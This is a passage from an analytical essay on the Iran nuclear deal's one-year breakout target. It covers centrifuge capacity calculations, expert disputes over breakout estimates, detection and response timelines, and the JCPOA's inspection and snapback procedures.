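A full year would require an average output of about 0.87 SWU. Leaving 0.4% in the waste would shorten each result by about a month, but the arithmetic assumes that the plant works perfectly from the first day. According to *Uranium*, the estimate of roughly a year rested on the IR-1's observed performance, which was several times lower than its theoretical capacity, and on the existing layout of the cascades at Natanz, which suited reactor fuel better than bomb material. The official claim was therefore only just plausible. Critics who expected Iran to rearrange its cascades or reconnect stored machines estimated shorter times.

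Negotiators could let Iran run more centrifuges by setting a shorter breakout target or a lower limit on its stock of 3.67% enriched uranium gas. The table uses the same arithmetic to give the approximate number of IR-1s, at 1 SWU a year each, that Iran could run under different targets and limits.

| Stock of gas allowed | Six-month target | One-year target | Two-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,700 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
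| 300 kg | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 kg | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1,100 |

With a one-year target, Iran would have had to give up about 300 centrifuges for each additional 100 kg of gas it kept. Keeping 1,000 kg instead of 300 kg would have halved the number of centrifuges it could run.

A one-year breakout time required limits on both centrifuges and enriched uranium. About 1,100 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67% is enough to make weapons-grade uranium for one bomb without enriching any natural uranium, and Iran had nearly seven times that amount. If Iran had kept all the gas and cut its centrifuges to 5,060, it could have broken out in four to five months. If it had cut the gas to 300 kg but kept all 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges, it would have needed less than three months.

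### The public defence

Blinken (2015) presented the administration's case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee two weeks before the outline of the deal was ready. In *Update on Iran Negotiations*, he said that a year would provide "more than enough time to detect and act on any Iranian transgression" and that sanctions relief would be easy to reverse if Iran cheated. He did not explain how long detection or a decision would take. Samore had used a similar phrase the year before, but had said explicitly what the time was for.

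On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, Switzerland, the negotiators announced a framework for the final agreement. In remarks released by the State Department, Kerry said that Iran would cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98% and its installed centrifuges by more than two thirds. He said that the breakout time would rise from two or three months to a year.

The American Presidency Project's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Iran Framework Agreement* (2015) is the transcript of a telephone briefing that officials gave reporters the same day. One of the anonymous speakers was evidently Moniz, since he called Salehi his counterpart. He said the limits on working centrifuges and on research were both meant to achieve a one-year breakout time. He thought the limits and inspections together would provide confidence that Iran was not pursuing a weapon and "timely detection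 if they are".

Barack Obama put more weight on inspections, according to another official on the call, because a secret programme was "widely seen as the most likely way" for Iran to seek a bomb. This was a problem for the one-year target, which applied to the plants that Iran had declared. The Washington Institute (2015) noted that public debate about a good deal still focused mainly on those plants. The administration planned to monitor the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, to make it hard for Iran to divert anything to a hidden site.

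Supporters outside government also pointed out that the one-year figure applied only to the uranium route. Iran had been building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year. The JCPOA required Iran to alter the reactor so that it could not make useful quantities of plutonium suitable for a bomb. Brookings' *Based on Breakout Timelines*, a commentary in favour of the deal, estimated that Iran could not have a replacement reactor before 2035, let alone a plant to separate the plutonium. By that estimate, the plutonium route would still take many years after the uranium route had become short again.

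### How long the year would last

In February 2015 a reporter asked an official whether Iran would remain a year from a bomb's worth of material throughout the agreement. The official said the one-year margin would last for "a double-digit number of years", according to the State Department transcript *Background Briefing* (2015). When the reporter took this to mean ten, the official replied that it could be more but not less.

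On the Lausanne call, the official who was evidently Moniz promised a breakout time of "at least a year for 10 years" and said the deal went "a bit beyond that". A "soft landing" would follow, he said, as Iran earned the trust of other countries. He said Obama had told the negotiators not to think of the deal as having a single length. Some limits would expire after 10 years and others after 15, while some of the monitoring would continue for 20 or 25 years or permanently.

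The limits on making centrifuges would loosen first. After eight years, Iran could begin making up to 200 a year of each of two advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, but without rotors, the parts that spin. After year ten, it could make complete machines and begin replacing the IR-1s at Natanz. The limits on enrichment level and stockpile size would last until year 15, when every physical restriction on enrichment would end.

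Shortly after Lausanne, Obama acknowledged a "more relevant fear" than early cheating in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, as KPBS's *Obama* (2015) recounts. By years 13 to 15 of the deal, Iran would have centrifuges that enriched uranium fairly rapidly, and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

The State Department tried to take this back. In an exchange transcribed in Grabien's *Marie Harf*, its spokeswoman, Marie Harf, told reporters that Obama had been describing what might happen without a deal. This was hard to believe because, as a reporter pointed out, Iran without a deal was already two to three months from breakout, not 13 years away from the danger. Asked whether Iran would still be a year from breakout after year 13, Harf repeated the promise that it would be for at least ten years and said that the later years were still under negotiation.

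Obama's prediction that breakout time would be "almost down to zero" in year 13 was probably too pessimistic. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated the decline from the final text, assuming that an IR-6 was equal to five IR-1s and an IR-8 to 17. Each year's permitted production would then equal 4,400 IR-1s. Five years of production, added to the original 5,060 machines, would cut the breakout time to about ten weeks in year 13. After the cap on Iran's enriched uranium expired, it would fall below three weeks by the end of year 16.

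Even those estimates may be too short. The figure for the IR-8 came from Iranian officials, and nobody outside Iran had performance data to test it. The calculation also counts centrifuges from the first year of production, when they would have no rotors, and assumes that Iran would have them all running. *Uranium* records a disagreement among its contributors about year 15. Some expected a breakout time of two to three months, the same as before the deal, and others expected a few weeks if Iran perfected its advanced models.

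Estimates of Iran's breakout time in later years were uncertain partly because its schedule for installing new centrifuges was confidential. Iran had to submit a long-term enrichment plan to the IAEA, and the JCPOA required it to follow the plan but did not include the details. Reports indicated that by the end of year 13 Iran would replace its IR-1s with a few thousand IR-2m or IR-4 machines, each three to five times as powerful. With 3,000 of them, the plant would have a capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year. If its stock of enriched uranium were still limited to 300 kg, Iran would need between three and a half and six months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

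In July 2016 the Associated Press obtained a document describing the plan and reported that Iran's breakout time would fall to six months when the first restrictions ended. The Forward's *State Department Denies 'Secret Document' in Iran Deal* reports that Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, denied there was any secret agreement. The document appeared to be the enrichment plan, which the six powers had reviewed and the administration had shown to Congress more than once. Toner also rejected the claim that the breakout time would be "cut in half, to six months, by year 11".

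Toner fairly answered the charge that the administration had hidden the plan from Congress, though the public still could not read the plan. His objection to the six-month figure is harder to assess because the Forward reports no alternative from him. Six months is within the range that the reported plan would allow by year 13. Whether Iran could reach that point two years earlier depended on how quickly it installed the centrifuges, and that schedule remained confidential.

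The defenders' main reply was to compare the expiring limits with having no limits at all. Toner argued that without a deal, Iran could install its second generation of centrifuges within months and a third within years. *Uranium* supports this, finding that an unrestricted programme might sooner have reduced the breakout time to weeks or days. If so, the agreement would have postponed the danger of a few weeks' breakout time to year 15. Critics could still object that Iran would reach that point legally and with fewer sanctions on its economy.

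Blinken also argued that Iran would remain bound never to build a nuclear weapon, and that the IAEA would keep its wider inspection rights after the limits on centrifuges ended. By then inspectors would have more than a decade of experience inside Iran's programme, which would help them recognise a violation but would not slow the centrifuges. If Iran needed three weeks to make a bomb's worth of material and inspectors reported the attempt after three days, other governments would have eighteen days left to stop it.

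## Whether the year was really a year

Breakout times were expected to fall to a few weeks or months only in the agreement's later years. But in 2015 several critics argued that Iran would be much less than a year from a bomb's worth of uranium even during the first ten years, when the strictest limits applied.

Alan Kuperman, who ran a non-proliferation programme at the University of Texas, made the most drastic claim. In a *New York Times* op-ed on 23 June 2015, three weeks before negotiators finished the text, he put the breakout time under the deal at about three months. Graham Allison and Gary Samore of Harvard University replied in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, and Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, replied in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*.

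Kuperman defended his estimate on 6 July in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He conceded that the official assumptions did produce a breakout time of about a year. His quarrel was with the assumptions, and he changed three of them:

- Iran could build a bomb with 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which halved the time from twelve months to six.
- It could turn some of its more highly enriched uranium from a solid back into gas, which cut the six months to four.
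- It could reinstall centrifuges from storage, which cut the four months to three.

### Centrifuges in storage

Kuperman thought it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave its roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges idle while racing for a bomb. Allison and Samore replied that most of them would be in a warehouse under constant IAEA surveillance, probably in pieces. Iran would need weeks or months to reassemble and repair them, and inspectors would notice immediately.

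Kuperman answered that he had described a gradual process, and that detection was irrelevant in an open dash for a bomb. He was right about detection, which gives other governments a chance to intervene but does not slow the centrifuges.

Nephew had a better reply, based on how fast Iran had installed centrifuges before. It installed just over 5,000 between November 2011 and November 2012, and another 6,000 the following year. At that pace, it would need more than two years to reinstall 13,000. Technicians also have to balance the machines and bring them up to speed, and hurried work tends to break them. Nephew acknowledged that Iran might install stored machines faster because it would not have to make them first.

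Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA inspections, also thought reinstallation would be slow. But he told Business Insider for *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal* that the 1,000 more advanced IR-2m centrifuges could make a difference. They filled only six cascades and could nearly double the permitted plant's capacity.

David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated how reinstalling centrifuges would affect breakout time once the deal's final text was public. His institute took no position on whether Congress should support the deal. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, testimony to a Senate committee, Albright (2015) put the breakout time at 12 to 14 months if Iran used about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and reinstalled no others. His estimate fell to 9 or 10 months if Iran reinstalled two cascades of IR-1s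 a month, and to 6 or 7 months if it reinstalled the IR-2ms first.

The pace he assumed was close to the official one. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had told the same committee that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall everything, which Albright converted to between two and slightly over three cascades a month. Another of the six powers assumed no more than two a month. The main disagreement was over which machines Iran would install first.

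Five years later, Albright and Burkhard reported in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that the US Energy Department had assumed Iran would reinstall only IR-1s. Their newer model gave a breakout time of 12.4 months on that assumption, and seven to eight months if Iran also reinstalled the IR-2ms. So Kuperman was wrong that officials had ignored the stored machines altogether, but they had left out the IR-2ms, which mattered most. The institute's estimate for reinstalling only IR-1s had risen by about three months between 2015 and 2020, so the choice of model could matter as much as some of the disputed assumptions.

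Whether Iran would have relied on the IR-2ms is a matter of judgement. It had never enriched uranium in the six IR-2m cascades at its main plant, though it had run one at the neighbouring pilot plant for several years. Albright thought the much shorter breakout would be worth the risk. Eric Brewer, a former official at the National Intelligence Council, disagreed in 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thought Iran would probably have used less efficient machines unless it had gained more experience with advanced ones in the meantime.

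Albright and Burkhard point out that Iran reinstalled an IR-2m cascade at the pilot plant soon after it began exceeding the JCPOA's limits in July 2019. This shows that Iran wanted to use the machines, but restoring one cascade for research is much less risky than depending on six in a race for a bomb. The official assumption was a reasonable guess about what Iran would do, but a weak basis for promising "at least" a year.

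Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its spare IR-1s. Nephew thought this would be a serious mistake, because Iran would then demand a factory to replace machines that wore out. A legitimate factory would make it harder to spot centrifuges being made for a secret plant. Albright more narrowly proposed dismantling the IR-2ms in a way that made them difficult or impossible to reuse. That would have removed most of the problem without giving Iran a reason to make new IR-1s.

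The final text required Iran to store the machines and remove the cascade pipework, but apparently not to remove all the equipment that feeds gas into the cascades and collects it afterwards. In July 2016 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Iran could restore its former capacity within 45 days. Heinonen's brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, called it plausible that Iran could reinstall every machine in that time. This is hard to reconcile with what Heinonen had said a year earlier. To meet the 45-day mark, Iran would have had to install about 7,600 centrifuges a month, some fifteen times its average in its fastest year.

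### Uranium in solid form

Kuperman's second objection was about uranium oxide, a solid that cannot go into a centrifuge. He warned in his op-ed that the deal seemed to let Iran keep large amounts of enriched uranium in this form and turn it back into gas within weeks. Allison and Samore agreed about the chemistry but said that Iran would have to dilute the oxide or send it abroad.

Nephew reached a similar conclusion from the American fact sheet on the Lausanne framework. The fact sheet stated that Iran would reduce its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, but did not specify the chemical form. Iran had never had 10,000 kg in gas form, so the larger figure had to include oxide, and Nephew inferred that the 300 kg limit did too. Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, read the limit the same way, and the final text confirmed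 this reading.

In his reply, Kuperman discussed a different stock, the uranium that Iran had enriched to nearly 20% for a research reactor in Tehran. The Lausanne fact sheet did not mention it, and Iran was insisting on keeping it as reactor fuel. Kuperman cited an estimate by Albright and a colleague that Iran could cut its breakout time from twelve months to about eight by converting just 16% of this material back into gas.

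The Institute for Science and International Security's *Removing Stocks of Near 20 Percent Enriched Uranium* (2015) put Iran's total stock at about 228 kg. About 60 kg was in finished reactor fuel, 43 kg was oxide powder, and the other 125 kg was scrap, waste or material still being processed. As calculated earlier, about 130 kg is enough for one bomb after a few weeks of further enrichment, but Iran would first have to convert it to gas. In *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, Albright (2014) expected the conversion to take months, though Iran could enrich other uranium in the meantime.

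The final text largely removed this danger. Before it received most of the sanctions relief, Iran had to make the near-20% oxide into fuel plates for the Tehran reactor, dilute it to 3.67% or less, or sell it abroad. It had to dilute or sell any scrap it could not use in the plates. For 15 years it could not build or operate a plant to turn the plates or scrap back into gas. Kuperman's objection was fair when he wrote his reply, but the final text made it out of date eight days later.

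The 300 kg limit still depended on Iran's compliance. Albright expected 5,000 IR-1s to produce about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month, so to stay under the limit Iran would have to keep diluting or selling the gas, or stop enriching. If Iran accumulated more than about 1,200 kg, its breakout time could fall below six months.

### A smaller bomb

Kuperman's third objection was that the official estimate assumed too much uranium for each bomb. He cited a 1995 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The study estimated that a builder with "low technical capability" would need 13 kg of highly enriched uranium to make a bomb roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, while a builder with high capability would need 4 kg.

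Allison and Samore answered that the agreed figure was 25 kg and that only an expert could manage with less. They said most specialists thought a first bomb would need more. Kuperman replied, correctly, that the IAEA's figure is not a minimum. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, also uses a smaller quantity: it allows about 3,900 SWU for each bomb made from natural uranium, which implies roughly 20 kg of weapons-grade material.

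Nephew called this Kuperman's "most salient argument". He accepted that a smaller bomb might work but doubted that Iran would choose one, because a government that had risked so much would want its first bomb to be as reliable as possible.

This is a good reason to expect Iran to use more than 13 kg, but it does not rule out a smaller bomb. Kuperman argued that after three months other governments could not be sure whether Iran had one. Iran might then threaten to use a bomb against anyone who attacked its plants, and those governments would have to decide whether it was bluffing. The IAEA's figure gives a reasonable estimate of when Iran might have enough material for a bomb, but a government that wanted to be confident of acting before Iran reached that point would need to assume a smaller quantity.

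### Heinonen's seven to eight months

Heinonen twice estimated a breakout time of seven to eight months, for different reasons. The first estimate came before Lausanne, when the press was reporting that Iran would keep about 6,500 working IR-1s. In the Washington Institute fact sheet, he assumed Iran would also keep 500 kg of gas enriched to 3.5%.

The negotiators then agreed on tighter limits. With 5,060 machines and Heinonen's own figure of 5,000 SWU per bomb, Iran would need almost twelve months if it started with natural uranium. Using the permitted stock would reduce that to a little under ten.

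Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, used the Lausanne limits but assumed each centrifuge could do more work. They reported that American officials used 0.9 to 1 SWU a year for the IR-1, while Iran used 0.66. But Salehi had said in August 2014 that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. Heinonen and Henderson presumed he was measuring by the weight of the gas, and converted his figure to 1.3 SWU for the uranium alone.

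That figure is closer to a maximum than an average, because Salehi said "less than" two. In IAEA data, the machines only occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more. Heinonen and Henderson suggested that broken or disconnected centrifuges might have hidden the IR-1's true capacity. Nephew thought this unlikely, since Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and had little reason to hold its machines back. Both Iranian figures were also convenient for Iran, since the low one made its programme look less dangerous in the negotiations and the high one made its engineers look more capable.

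Heinonen and Henderson were also concerned about the cascades at Iran's pilot plant. If Iran kept them, they could supply another 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, enough to reduce the breakout time to eight months. Albright's June testimony listed the removal of several hundred IR-2m and IR-4 machines from that plant among the Lausanne terms, so most of this extra capacity would also go into storage.

### Changing one input at a time

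The standard calculation can show how much each disagreement mattered. In the starting case, worked out earlier, 5,060 IR-1s each provide 0.9 SWU a year, or about 380 SWU a month in total. At that rate, the remaining 4,420 SWU take 11.6 months.

If Iran adds centrifuges during the dash, the plant's output grows. Suppose that it starts at c SWU a month and that new machines raise this monthly output by a each month. After t months the plant has done

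ct + ½at²

In this calculation, breakout takes 4,420 SWU of work, and output starts at 380 SWU a month. Two IR-1 cascades contain about 340 machines, so adding two cascades a month raises the monthly output by 25.5 SWU each time. Setting 380t + 12.75t² equal to 4,420, where t is the number of months, gives a breakout time of about nine months.

The table changes one input at a time and holds the others constant. Its figures use an assumed output of 4 SWU a year per IR-2m and exclude the time needed to convert oxide into gas.

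| Input (starting value) | New value | Breakout time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWU a year per IR-1 (0.9) | 0.66 | 15.9 months | +4.3 |
| | 1.0 | 10.5 months | −1.1 |
| | 1.3 | 8.1 months | −3.5 |
| Weapons-grade uranium per bomb (27.8 kg) | 20 kg | 7.7 months | −3.9 |
| | 13 kg | 4.1 months | −7.5 |
| Starting stock (300 kg of 3.67% gas) | None | 14.1 months | +2.5 |
| | 500 kg | 10.0 months | −1.6 |
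| | 1,000 kg | 5.8 months | −5.8 |
| | 300 kg, plus 36 kg of near-20% uranium | 8.1 months | −3.5 |
| Machines added (none) | 340 IR-1s a month | 9.0 months | −2.6 |
| | 500 IR-1s a month | 8.3 months | −3.3 |
| | 1,000 IR-2ms in three months, then 340 IR-1s a month | 6.7 months | −4.9 |
| | All stored machines at Natanz within 45 days | 3.5 months | −8.1 |

The results are close to Albright's 2015 estimates of about eight months with the near-20% uranium, 9 to 10 months with extra IR-1s, and 6 to 7 months with the IR-2ms. Real breakout times would probably be somewhat longer, because the formula describes ideal cascades. Iran's cascades were less efficient, and its engineers would have had to enrich natural uranium in four steps, to 3.5%, 20%, 60% and weapons grade. Albright and Burkhard warn that the formula seriously underestimates the time Iran would need. The changes in the last column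 are therefore more reliable than the totals.

Given his assumptions, Kuperman's estimate of three months was, if anything, generous to the administration. A smaller bomb cuts the time by more than half, because the permitted stock then supplies a larger share of the material. With a 13 kg bomb and 36 kg of near-20% uranium, the centrifuges would have only about 500 SWU left to do, which would take roughly six weeks. Converting the oxide might take longer than that.

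Kuperman's comparison with the situation before the deal was less fair. He said that three months would be very little improvement on the existing breakout time, which officials put at two to three months. But the official figure assumed a full significant quantity. For Kuperman's 13 kg bomb, the roughly 9,900 IR-1s that were then enriching uranium could have produced enough material in about five weeks from Iran's large stock of low-enriched gas. Under the deal's limits, producing the same amount would have taken about four months, more than three times as long.

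Little of the dispute was about physics. Everyone accepted the formula, and nobody denied that a skilled designer could use less than 25 kg of U-235. The IR-1's output was a factual question, and years of inspection data supported the official range rather than 1.3 SWU. The final text settled the arguments about oxide and dealt with most of the near-20% uranium.

The remaining disagreements were mainly about what Iran would do. Its leaders would have to decide how small a first bomb they could trust, and its engineers whether to rely on the IR-2ms. Neither inspectors nor laboratory scientists could know those decisions in advance. If Iran made the cautious choices, a year was a fair estimate. But a government planning its response would have been wiser to allow for six or seven months, and for less if it thought Iran might risk a smaller bomb.

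## Whether a year was enough to respond

Even if Iran really needed a year to break out, that year was useful only if other governments could stop the attempt in time. They would have to notice it, agree on a response and carry the response out before Iran had enough material for a bomb:

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time

Olli Heinonen proposed a version of this test in his Washington Institute fact sheet. He compared breakout time with detection time plus action time, and defined action time as the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. By that definition, action time continues after governments impose sanctions, until Iran complies.

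Supporters of a deal used the same comparison. In *Inflection Point* (2013), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, defined a "breakout capability" as the point at which Iran could make bomb material too quickly or too secretly for others to detect it and respond in time. He wanted an agreement that would lengthen the breakout time and shorten the detection time, and he wanted the United States to remain willing and able to use force.

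### Adding up the delays

In *The Iran Time Bomb*, a *Washington Post* article published during the 2015 talks, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh argued that a year might not be enough time to respond. Michael Hayden had run the CIA, and Ray Takeyh was an Iran specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Their account began with the first sign that Iran was cheating. Several intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the nuclear laboratories would want to examine the evidence. The director of national intelligence could take months to become confident enough to present a case to the president. The United States would then have to pass the evidence to the IAEA while protecting its sources.

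Next, the IAEA would ask Iran for access. The authors expected Iran to dispute the evidence, negotiate at length and finally offer partial access while withholding important data and staff. This could take months too. If the IAEA discovered the violation first, the United States would still want to check the finding for itself.

After the IAEA found Iran in violation, the case would go to the Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto. By one estimate, debate there would take "at least a few more months." Only then could the Council impose new sanctions, which would take time to hurt an economy that the agreement had reopened to trade.

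The authors gave no exact figures. The table counts "months" as two to three and "a few more months" as three to four.

| Step | Shorter case | Longer case |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies check the evidence | 2 months | 3 months |
| The IAEA seeks access and reaches a finding | 2 months | 3 months |
| The Security Council debates and votes | 3 months | 4 months |
| Total before new sanctions | 7 months | 10 months |
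| Time left from a 12-month breakout | 5 months | 2 months |
| Time left from a 7-month breakout | None | None |

The count starts at the first sign of cheating, so any time Iran had already spent cheating would have to be subtracted from the last two rows. But some steps could overlap. If American agencies checked the evidence while the IAEA was questioning Iran, the total would fall to between five and seven months.

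The United States could also bomb Iran's plants without waiting for the Security Council. Hayden and colleagues doubted that it would, because it had never used force over a violation of an arms control agreement. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet Union, the other party to the most important of those agreements, could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have. American aircraft attacked Iranian enrichment plants in 2025, though in very different circumstances.

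### Arguments about the evidence

In *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, published in The National Interest, the Israeli arms control specialist Emily Landau worried more about the decision to respond than about detecting a breakout. She expected political trouble at every stage of a "detection-decision-action" chain and thought it was unclear who would be in charge. She also expected the governments that had negotiated the deal to have little desire to find a violation, because they would be proud of the deal and eager for new business with Iran.

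She gave two examples from late 2014, when the interim agreement was in force. An independent research institute reported evidence that Iran had fed uranium gas into IR-5 centrifuges, an advanced model. When the United States told Iran to stop, Iran replied that it would test the machines whenever necessary and that doing so broke no rule. Around the same time, a report that Iran was illegally buying parts for its Arak reactor led American experts to argue over whether the purchases violated the interim agreement or only UN sanctions.

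Landau predicted more of these "interpretation wars", which would use up time because each government would judge the evidence partly by its own political interests. Even governments that accepted the facts could disagree about whether the violation was serious enough to justify confronting Iran.

The IR-5 case supports Landau's point about decisions, but not a general fear of slow detection. Outsiders spotted the test quickly and Washington raised it with Iran, but the two governments then disagreed about what the agreement allowed. Iran would find it much harder to present enrichment to 90% as a matter of interpretation, since the JCPOA set the limit at 3.67%. Landau's argument is therefore stronger for minor or ambiguous violations than for the open breakout that the one-year figure measured.

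### Why a one-year standard depended on force

How quickly the Security Council imposed sanctions mattered less if they could not change Iran's course within a year. Robert Goldston, a physicist at Princeton University, thought Iran would openly break an agreement at an inspected plant only under extreme circumstances, in which "no financial sanctions of any kind would change its course". He called it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to reverse such a decision in a year, and thought military action would then be "the best bad option".

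Chin and Lincy, of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, quoted Goldston in February 2015 and drew the broader conclusion that any agreement built on a one-year breakout time had to rely on the threat of force, which some of its supporters did not seem to realise. The *New York Times* columnist Roger Cohen had contrasted a "war camp", which wanted Iran to give up every centrifuge, with a "curtailment camp", which would accept limited enrichment and a one-year margin. He had not explained what the curtailment camp would do if Iran broke the agreement.

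A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing on the talks (*Senate Hearing 113-677*) similarly predicted that a year's warning would give the United States time to act but probably leave it only a military option. The speaker doubted that governments could quickly rebuild the sanctions after lifting them.

Kahl had also doubted that sanctions would work quickly, although he was arguing against a different policy. Some analysts wanted to increase the pressure until Iran dismantled its whole programme. He replied that nobody had explained how more sanctions would threaten the government before Iran reached a breakout capability. Iran's leaders seemed to believe that their country had survived worse in its eight-year war with Iraq, which killed hundreds of thousands of Iranians and cost over half a trillion dollars.

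Supporters and critics of the talks therefore had similar doubts about sanctions. But officials, unlike Samore, rarely said that the year was meant to allow time for military action.

### An open dash

Governments could respond much faster if they were willing to use force. Heinonen thought that if Iran did not try to hide a violation, the IAEA would detect it within two weeks at worst. The agency's board would need another week or two to take formal action, such as referring the case to the Security Council, which he thought would leave reasonable time to respond. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute (2015) also expected inspectors to discover a dash at declared plants within one to two weeks, provided that Iran carried out the Lausanne terms as intended.

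In March 2015, Crisis Group replied to the argument about ambiguous evidence. It argued that any trace of uranium enriched beyond civilian levels would raise the alarm. Making bomb material would also take so much enrichment that Iran could hardly pass it off as an accident. Such evidence would make a firm response look legitimate, and the United States and Israel probably had plans ready. Since American forces were already in the Persian Gulf, they could launch air strikes "in a matter of days", with or without international approval. Crisis Group therefore saw little practical difference between breakout times of six, 12 and 24 months.

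FPRI, which opposed the American negotiating position, also thought the extra months had little military value, because the United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to do what damage they could to Iran's plants. It doubted that diplomacy would work during a breakout, since a government already racing for a bomb was unlikely to change its mind.

FPRI even suggested that a shorter breakout time might be a better deterrent. Iran's leaders might never start a breakout if they believed the United States would have no choice but to attack promptly, but they might take the risk if they expected months of discussion and bargaining. The argument is plausible only if they believed an attack would come. A short deadline might also push a president into bombing on weak evidence, or convince him that it was already too late.

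Crisis Group offered some evidence that a short breakout time does not by itself lead a country to rush for a bomb. By its account, Iran had for four years been less than six months from having enough material for a bomb and had not tried to make a weapon. That weakens the idea that Iran was only waiting for its breakout time to become short enough, but it does not show whether fear of detection, fear of attack or a lack of interest held Iran back.

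Bombing might also fail to stop the enrichment. FPRI thought Iran would attempt a contested breakout at Fordow, which was deep enough to survive Israeli and perhaps American air strikes. The best time to attack would be while Iran was moving centrifuges and other equipment back into the plant, but other governments might not accept that as grounds for war. Once the centrifuges were running underground, more months of warning would help little if air strikes could not reach them.

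### How the JCPOA tried to save time

The negotiators tried to shorten the delays the critics had listed. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and includes its text as an annex.

For declared plants, the JCPOA allowed inspectors to use instruments that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that reported their own status. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, explain that inspectors had previously relied on metal seals and carried data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna by hand, which took days. The IAEA could also visit Natanz every day for 15 years and continuously monitor the centrifuges in storage, and Iran agreed to accept a pool of 130 to 150 designated inspectors.

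Undeclared sites needed a different procedure, because Iran could refuse to let inspectors in. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access in writing, and a series of deadlines began:

- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or another way of resolving the concern.
- If they failed, the Joint Commission, which represented the parties to the deal, had seven days to advise on a solution.
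- Iran then had three days to carry it out.

The process for resolving a dispute over access totaled 24 days, but the agreement set no deadline for the clarification stage. INSS, an Israeli research institute, notes that only the IAEA could start the process, so a government with its own suspicions first had to convince the agency. Under rules published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the Commission had to meet within three days of a request about disputed access.

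The Commission had eight members (the six powers, the European Union and Iran) and needed five votes for a decision. Iran, Russia and China could not block access by themselves, but could if one of the other five members sided with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) points out that the Commission's role was to "advise" on the "necessary means". If Iran still refused, the other parties had to take the case through the deal's separate dispute procedure. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which was critical of these rules, estimated that the whole access process could take 24 to 54 days.

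Iran could use a delay of several weeks to empty a building, though it might struggle to remove every trace of uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described an IAEA report on Iran's record of failing to declare nuclear material, delaying inspectors and trying unsuccessfully to clean up sites. Inspectors can find evidence long after the event, but they may not find it soon enough. Heinonen expected the analysis of environmental samples to take at least two months, and a second set of samples and Iran's explanations to take at least another month. Weapon work that uses no nuclear material would leave no uranium for inspectors to find.

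Under the snapback procedure, any party that believed another had broken the deal could complain to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the issue. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, after which the Commission had five days to consider the opinion of a three-member advisory board. If the complaining government was still dissatisfied after these 35 days, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".

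The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If it did not adopt one, the sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, but could not use its veto to prevent their return. If no country proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so, so nobody could stop the process by refusing to schedule a vote.

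The deadlines add up to 65 days, or 89 if the dispute began with a refusal to admit inspectors. The earlier table allowed five to seven months for access and the Security Council. But the parties could extend the first two stages by consensus. Britain, France and Germany began the process on 14 January 2020, and by 4 February the discussion period had become indefinite, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

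Snapback could legally restore the sanctions within weeks, but it could not speed up their economic effect on Iran. The resolution also protected contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned. In Iran Watch's *The Iran Deal* (2016), an expert panel that met that June thought the president could restore American sanctions immediately and that most foreign banks and companies with American business would leave Iran. However, it expected this leverage to weaken within two or three years, as European and Asian firms invested more in Iran.

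The next table compares three responses to an open dash that inspectors detect after two weeks. The air campaign row allows two weeks for the IAEA board to meet and three weeks for the campaign itself. The snapback row uses the full 65 days. The last row adds the two weeks of detection time to the critics' seven to ten months.

| Response | Time needed | Left from 6 months | Left from 12 months | Left from 24 months |
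|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 1½ months | 4½ months | 10½ months | 22½ months |
| Snapback | 2½ months | 3½ months | 9½ months | 21½ months |
| New sanctions after the slow chain | 7½ to 10½ months | None | 1½ to 4½ months | 13½ to 16½ months |

Air strikes do not need the remaining months, since a breakout time of six months is enough for them, as Crisis Group argued. Sanctions would have to change Iran's mind in those months, and anyone who shared Goldston's view would doubt that even the nine and a half months after snapback were enough.

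### The covert route

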